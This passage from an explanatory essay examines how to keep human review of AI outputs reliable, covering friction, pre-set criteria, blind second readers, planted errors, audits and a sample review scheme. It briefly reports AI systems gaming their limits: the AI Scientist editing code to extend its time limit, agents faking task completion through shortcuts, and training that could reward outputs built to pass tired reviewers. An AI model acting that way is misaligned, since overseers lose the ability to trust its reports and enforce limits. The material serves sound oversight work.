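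People may also give up. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, gave British and American adults everyday problems that tend to provoke biased decisions. Of those without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 83% of those who could click to consult one. The share was 70% among those who had to message the chatbot before answering, and 65% among those who had to message one that encouraged them to reflect instead of giving answers. The two required chatbots each raised the median time from about six minutes to nearly ten.

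The chatbot that gave answers reduced several biases. In one problem, participants saw a random number and then estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day. The chatbot cut the number's effect on the median estimate from 24,000 to 2,000. But in a problem about magazine subscriptions, it gave incoherent advice and made a bias worse. People seem to have followed its advice in both cases. The reflective chatbot took as long and helped with fewer problems, although it made people more consistent on a moral dilemma. All of these comparisons are uncertain because so many people dropped out.

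The case for slowing the reviewer down is therefore strongest when decisions are rare and hard to undo, the AI is wrong fairly often, and the reviewer has evidence she can check. It is weak for routine approvals of a reliable system, where she would lose time on every output and might introduce more errors than she caught. Answering first may also do harm if she is short of time. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which early access to AI improved people's critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when they had plenty of time.

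None of these experiments shows that the benefit lasts once people are used to the friction. Most ran for a single session. Yan tested the student teachers again about two weeks later, but without AI, and found no significant difference between the groups. BIT also found no lasting effect on new problems after removing the chatbot. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that fixed friction sometimes became frustrating even in short writing tasks, and left the friction's effects over days or weeks to future research.

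The best evidence on how long the effect of friction lasts comes from a three-week study of mobile app warnings by Vance and colleagues. At the start, people refused 87% of the apps that asked for risky permissions. By the end, they refused 55% if the warning always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing. People also heeded the warnings more after a break of at least a day, which suggests that showing warnings less often would help.

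Those people saw about 71 warnings each over the three weeks. A programmer supervising a busy agent could see that many permission prompts in a day.

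## Written criteria, independent checks and review of patterns

A reviewer who has to wait 30 seconds or record her own answer first still judges the same outputs alone, by a standard she may not have written down. An organisation can write the standard down in advance or give the output to a second person who hasn't seen the first reviewer's answer. It can also stop asking for approval of every item and instead check for patterns across the results.

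### Criteria fixed in advance

The organisation writes and dates its criteria for acceptable outputs before anyone sees the outputs. Reviewers then judge each item against those criteria. If a reviewer slowly becomes more lenient, her colleagues can compare her decisions with the criteria and may notice the change.

Some of the best evidence that it matters when reviewers set their criteria comes from hiring. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found that people evaluating applicants for a stereotypically male job treated whichever credentials a male applicant had as the important ones. The discrimination disappeared when they committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex. A reviewer who reads an AI's output before deciding what matters could make a similar mistake and treat whatever the output does well as most important.

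The evidence for written criteria in general is weaker. Some universities improved their hiring after introducing scoring rubrics, but they made other changes at the same time. A criterion such as "promise" is also vague enough to allow the biases it was meant to remove.

Criteria for AI outputs are hard to write in advance, because people often don't know what they want until they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine programmers who wrote criteria for judging how well a language model picked out the names in tweets. Five of them reinterpreted their criteria to fit what the model produced. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. An output with seven proper nouns out of ten would fail the first rule and pass the second, so the approval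 rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

But the same five people also found kinds of mistakes they hadn't foreseen and wanted to add criteria for them. One participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. A sensible procedure is therefore to read a trial batch, then write the criteria and finalize them before the real work begins. A reviewer who later has a good reason to change a criterion can date the change and re-mark a sample of old outputs under the new version.

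Two people can also read the same criterion differently. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted to leave out "Nike" if the tweet said "#Nike", while another only wanted the symbol removed. An example of a pass and a fail beside each criterion would have exposed this difference. Named criteria don't guarantee a steady standard either. The Duke researchers who judged research ideas on originality, clarity and other criteria still scored an unchanged idea higher the second time. Re-marking the same few items every month would help reveal such drift.

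In the tweet experiment, an AI tool suggested the criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleased that its suggestions matched what they wanted. The tool may have predicted their criteria accurately, or they may have anchored on its list. One participant, who had expected fewer than the seven criteria it produced, deleted some and decided that the rest covered everything. If an AI system drafts the standard for its own work, its choice of criteria could determine much of the outcome before anyone approves an output.

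The other risk is box-ticking. A reviewer can answer "Does the output cite a source?" at a glance, but she has to open the cited page to answer "Does the cited page contain this figure?" Participants preferred to leave counts and formatting to ordinary code, so that people could focus on the criteria that need judgement. Even good criteria for single items don't limit the total error. The bank would have needed a separate limit on the average error to catch its $1 million overvaluation.

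### When do two reviewers miss the same error?

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses and she catches. Let *m* be each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The chance that an error gets past both is

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss an error by coincidence. The second is the extra chance that both miss it because they tend to miss the same errors. If *m* is 0.4, one reviewer lets through 40 errors in 100. Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated let through 16, but with a correlation of 0.5 they let through 28, which halves the benefit of adding the second reviewer. With a correlation of 1, they let through 40, the same as one reviewer.

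The formula assumes that an objection from either reviewer stops the item. If both must object, and they miss errors independently, 64 of every 100 errors get through, which is more than with one reviewer.

Reviewers who never meet can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each kind. Each reviewer misses 40% of all errors, and both miss the same 25%, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.38. Reducing the correlation further requires giving them different evidence. For example, one could check an extracted figure against the company's report, and the other against its filing with a regulator.

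The second reviewer also has to work without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. In forensic laboratories, an examiner who verifies a colleague's conclusion often already knows what it is. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites the only study of this practice in firearms examination, which found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if examiners disagreed 20% of the time without knowing the first conclusion, they would disagree only about 5% of the time when they knew it. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher status.

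The article calls such verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. In one proficiency test, an examiner who had reported a false match wrote that a colleague had verified it and agreed without further discussion.

Blind checking, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer, works much better for fingerprints. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of true matches. The researchers estimate that a second examiner working blind would disagree with 81% of those errors and repeat the other 19%. If the two examiners' errors were unrelated, the second would repeat only 8.8%, so the correlation between their errors is roughly 0.11. Blind checking works well partly because a few weak examiners made a large share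 of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be better.

When examiners judged the same prints again months later, they did not repeat 69.9% of their earlier misses. A reviewer with no colleague to ask could therefore get a useful second opinion by judging the same item again, if she waited long enough and didn't look up her first answer.

The second reviewer has to be reasonably good, as well as having a low correlation with the first. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while the human testers refused 143. Adding the check to the testers' review would have raised the number of commands caught from 143 to 943. Adding the testers to the check would have caught only 6 more, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

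The experimenters supplied those commands, which were clearly dangerous, so the result doesn't measure how well the check catches the agent's own mistakes. The check might make some of the same mistakes if the same company trained both it and the agent.

### Two readers for every mammogram

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms from the Dutch breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's decision, and the programme called the woman back for tests if either asked for it. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers another 82, an increase of 13%. But the second readers also called back 530 women who did not have cancer, or six to seven for each extra cancer. Of the extra invasive cancers, 59% were low-grade, compared with 40% of those the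 first readers found, so some might never have caused harm.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the two readers' misses. There were 866 cancers, including those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. The first readers missed 250 of them, and both readers missed 168. If second readers were as good as first readers and their misses were unrelated, both would have missed only about 72. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.5.

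That estimate is probably too high. Of the 168 cancers that both readers missed, 162 were found between screenings, and some of these may have been invisible or not yet present on the mammogram. If none of the 162 had been visible, the estimate would fall to about zero. The readers also weren't completely independent, because both knew whether the person who took the image had found it suspicious. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader.

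English breast screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements among 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending for the first time, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second called back about 2.3% of women either way.

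Second readers therefore seem to have been influenced by a colleague who suspected cancer, but not by one who found nothing wrong. The opposite happened with AI, when readers overlooked cancers it had left unmarked. Perhaps a colleague's finding of "nothing wrong" gives second readers little information because 95% of women get that result.

At these centres, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, so when a second reader goes along with the first, the case doesn't get that further review. Hiding the first reader's decision from the second was associated with slightly fewer unnecessary callbacks but no clear change in the number of cancers found. The comparison is weak because first readers also called back fewer women where their decisions were hidden, which the hiding can't explain.

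Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study that favours blind reading more strongly. The screening programme detected 83% of cancers when second readers worked blind and 76% when they did not, although it had no third reader to settle disagreements. The Dutch second readers may have followed a colleague's reassurance, which doesn't fit the English result very well.

Second readers can also easily break a rule that they work blind. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British systems let second readers remove the blinding themselves. An organisation that wants independent answers from the people who review its AI outputs would do better to withhold the first reviewer's answer until the second has recorded hers.

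### Errors planted on purpose

Airport security officers search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert, many airports use software that projects stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto the X-rays of some real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require this and the results also help identify officers who detect too few threats.

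An organisation can also plant errors in AI outputs, provided that approving one does no damage. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers changed only the text the tester saw, so approving the dangerous command could not run it.

The main practical problem is the number of planted errors needed. Suppose a team wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 17% to 5%, as the rate among Anthropic's testers did between the beginning and end of long sessions. If it plants *n* errors in each period, the standard error of the difference is

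√(0.17 × 0.83/*n* + 0.05 × 0.95/*n*)

With 100 planted errors per period, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the gap of 12 points is about 2.8 standard errors. With 20, the standard error is 9.7 points, and the gap is about 1.2 standard errors. By the usual significance test, a team planting 100 errors would detect the fall roughly four times in five, and a team planting 20 would detect it about one time in four. A team that can plant only 20 a week could combine five weeks' results, but it would detect the fall later.

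One missed error is weak evidence about a reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that misses could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and sees 20 planted errors a week will still miss at least one of them in 88% of weeks, so a rule that acted on every miss would interrupt good reviewers most weeks.

Planted errors also have to look like real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected threats look unrealistic. An officer who learns to recognise the fakes could have an excellent catch rate and still miss a real bomb. A team reviewing AI outputs could plant mistakes that the system made earlier, but it would only have the mistakes somebody caught, which were probably easier to spot.

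Planting errors may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Caruso and colleagues found that people's willingness to report a target shifts roughly in proportion to how common targets are. If 1% of outputs are wrong and planted errors raise the share to 11%, reviewers may reject outputs more readily. That helps while the planting continues, but the higher catch rate may not last once it stops.

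In *How one block of trials influences the next*, people judged images of skin lesions online. When the lesions they were looking for were rare, they became more reluctant to report them, but only if they were told after each image whether they had been right. This reluctance carried over into the next set of images. Telling a reviewer immediately that she has caught or missed a planted error may therefore keep her more alert, while saying nothing probably gives a better measure of her normal behaviour.

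Reviewers could also improve their catch rate by rejecting nearly everything, so the team has to count overcorrections too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and managers could reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who expected that would have more reason to look for the planted errors than to review the work.

### Fewer approvals, and whole plans

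A team that reviews less often can give each review more time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works only if the evidence of reliability comes from somewhere other than the approvals. Otherwise, a reviewer who accepts everything will help to relax the requirements, whether or not the agent is reliable.

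Anthropic's automatic mode sorts commands in this way. It blocks the ones that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest run. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in automatic mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

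Sorting actions by stakes can fail because the same action may be harmless in one place and damaging in another. Sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending it to a public site could reveal trade secrets, so Anthropic's check looks at the destination. Sorting also can't catch damage that builds up from individually harmless steps. Each 1% rise in the purchasing agent's spending limit was small and easy to reverse, so a sensible rule would have allowed all fifty.

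A team can also approve an agent's plan instead of its individual steps. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, which at least suggests that they read the plans. A plan also shows related choices together. An analyst who saw the proposed measure of productivity beside the proposed weighting of farms could ask for the alternative to each before the agent wrote any code.

But the agent may not do what the plan says. Passi and Singh call this the "goal-plan-execution gap", and give the example of the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had approved a plan to run the experiments within the limit would have had no reason to expect this.

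Passi and Singh saw similar problems in a computational biology laboratory, where agents appeared to complete tasks but closer review found shortcuts or misaligned data. Somebody therefore also needs to compare a sample of the approved plans with the record of what the agent did.

### Totals, direction and work done without the AI

Some shifts are visible only when someone looks at many items together. Each month, an auditor could add up all the changes approved since a fixed date and count how many went in each direction.

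A run of changes in the same direction can be an early warning. If increases and cuts were equally likely, six changes in a row would all go the same way only one time in 32. The spending limit would therefore look odd after six weeks, when it had risen by about 6%. The auditor should ask for an explanation before anyone reverses the changes. She should also break the total down, for example by district, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

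The auditor also needs to know what the total would have been without the AI. One way to find out is to have people do a random sample of the work unassisted. Suppose a person's valuation of a home typically differs from the AI's by 5%, apart from any lean. The average difference over *n* homes then has a standard error of 5%/√*n*, so a 1% lean reaches two standard errors after 100 homes, compared with the 400 sales needed to detect it from sale prices.

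This comparison also works for judgement calls. If analysts working alone split evenly between two measures of productivity, but 90% of those working with an agent choose the same one, the agent has probably influenced their choice, even though none of them made a mistake.

The sample has to be random, or staff may pick the easy items. People who have worked with the AI for a year may have picked up its bias, as participants did in the experiment with happy and sad faces. Their unassisted answers would then agree with the AI's, and the audit would miss the bias. Including a few people who have never used the system would help.

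### Which proposals have been tested?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi collected many of these ideas in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August 2026. They sort them into friction, decisions about what needs approval, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling and the design of the reviewer's role. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but other research has tested several of the ideas:

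| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the AI's | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Run automated checks as well as human review | Blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's test |
| Plant known errors | In routine use at airports; revealed a very low catch rate in Anthropic's test |
| Track review times and rejections | Detected changes among code reviewers, but couldn't separate carelessness from justified trust |
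| Train people to question outputs | Reduced commission errors by about a third in Skitka's experiment, but not omission errors |
| Move people between assisted and unassisted work | The paper cites a 1996 experiment on how reallocating tasks affects the monitoring of automation |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | New in this paper |
| Track whether the AI's style changes as reviewers tire | New in this paper |

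If companies treat every approval as a sign of success when they train agents, the training could favour confident summaries that a tired reviewer will accept. The last proposal, from Mitchell and colleagues, is to check for this by tracking whether outputs become smoother or easier to skim as reviewers show more signs of fatigue.

They also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval. A programmer who supervises her own agent does benefit, because each approval lets her get on with her work. A small team may have nobody else to ask, but it could at least ask a colleague on another project to review the few irreversible actions.

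Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, partly because planted errors, breaks and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time and so should keep working as that judgement declines. This is sensible, but most of the evidence comes from testing one measure at a time, so it doesn't show how much a second measure adds.

### A scheme for 1,000 outputs a week

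Suppose an investment fund uses an AI system to extract 1,000 emissions figures a week from company reports. About 100 of them will decide whether the fund sells a company's shares. The other 900 go into a database, where staff can correct them later. The fund could divide the work like this:

| Part | Procedure | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Staff write counting rules with examples after a trial batch, then mark the same ten old figures again every month | A moving standard |
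| Automated check | Software checks all 1,000 figures for the right company, year and unit | Errors that a simple rule can define |
| Two separate reviews | Two people check each of the 100 high-stakes figures, and a third settles any disagreement | Errors that one reviewer misses |
| Planted errors | Staff add 20 wrong figures to those 100 each week | A falling catch rate, or reviewers who miss the same errors |
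| Unassisted sample | Somebody extracts 25 random figures each week without the AI | Errors in the routine figures, and a shared lean |
| Monthly audit | Somebody compares totals for each industry with a fixed starting point and an outside source | A large change made up of small approved ones |

The first reviewer records her own figure before she sees the AI's, and the second reviewer never sees either one. At ten minutes a figure, two reviews of 120 figures take 40 hours. The unassisted sample takes about six more hours, at 15 minutes a figure. Approving all 1,000 figures at three minutes each would take 50 hours, so within the same time the fund has a few hours left for disagreements and the audit.

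However, it also lets through more errors in the routine figures. If 2% of the 900 are wrong and a quick approval would have caught a third of those, about six more errors a week will reach the database. The unassisted samples will show only roughly whether 2% is still a fair estimate, because even if a month's 100 figures contained no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

After five weeks, both reviewers will have seen 100 planted errors. If each missed 40, and 28 of those were the same errors, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The fund should then give one of them different evidence, such as the company's regulatory filings, before it pays for a third reviewer who would read the same report.

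The unassisted sample can show that the AI's figures tend to be higher or lower than the person's, even when both are defensible. Suppose that over four weeks the AI and the person chose different but reasonable figures for 20 of the 100, and the AI's was lower in 16. If each were equally likely to be lower, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The fund's manager could then change the counting rules, or keep the lower figures and record that decision.

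If the staff learned the counting rules from the AI, the reviewers' decisions and the unassisted sample may all agree with it even where it is wrong. The monthly audit's outside source would then be the fund's only real chance of finding the mistake, so that source shouldn't be a database that another company filled using the same AI.
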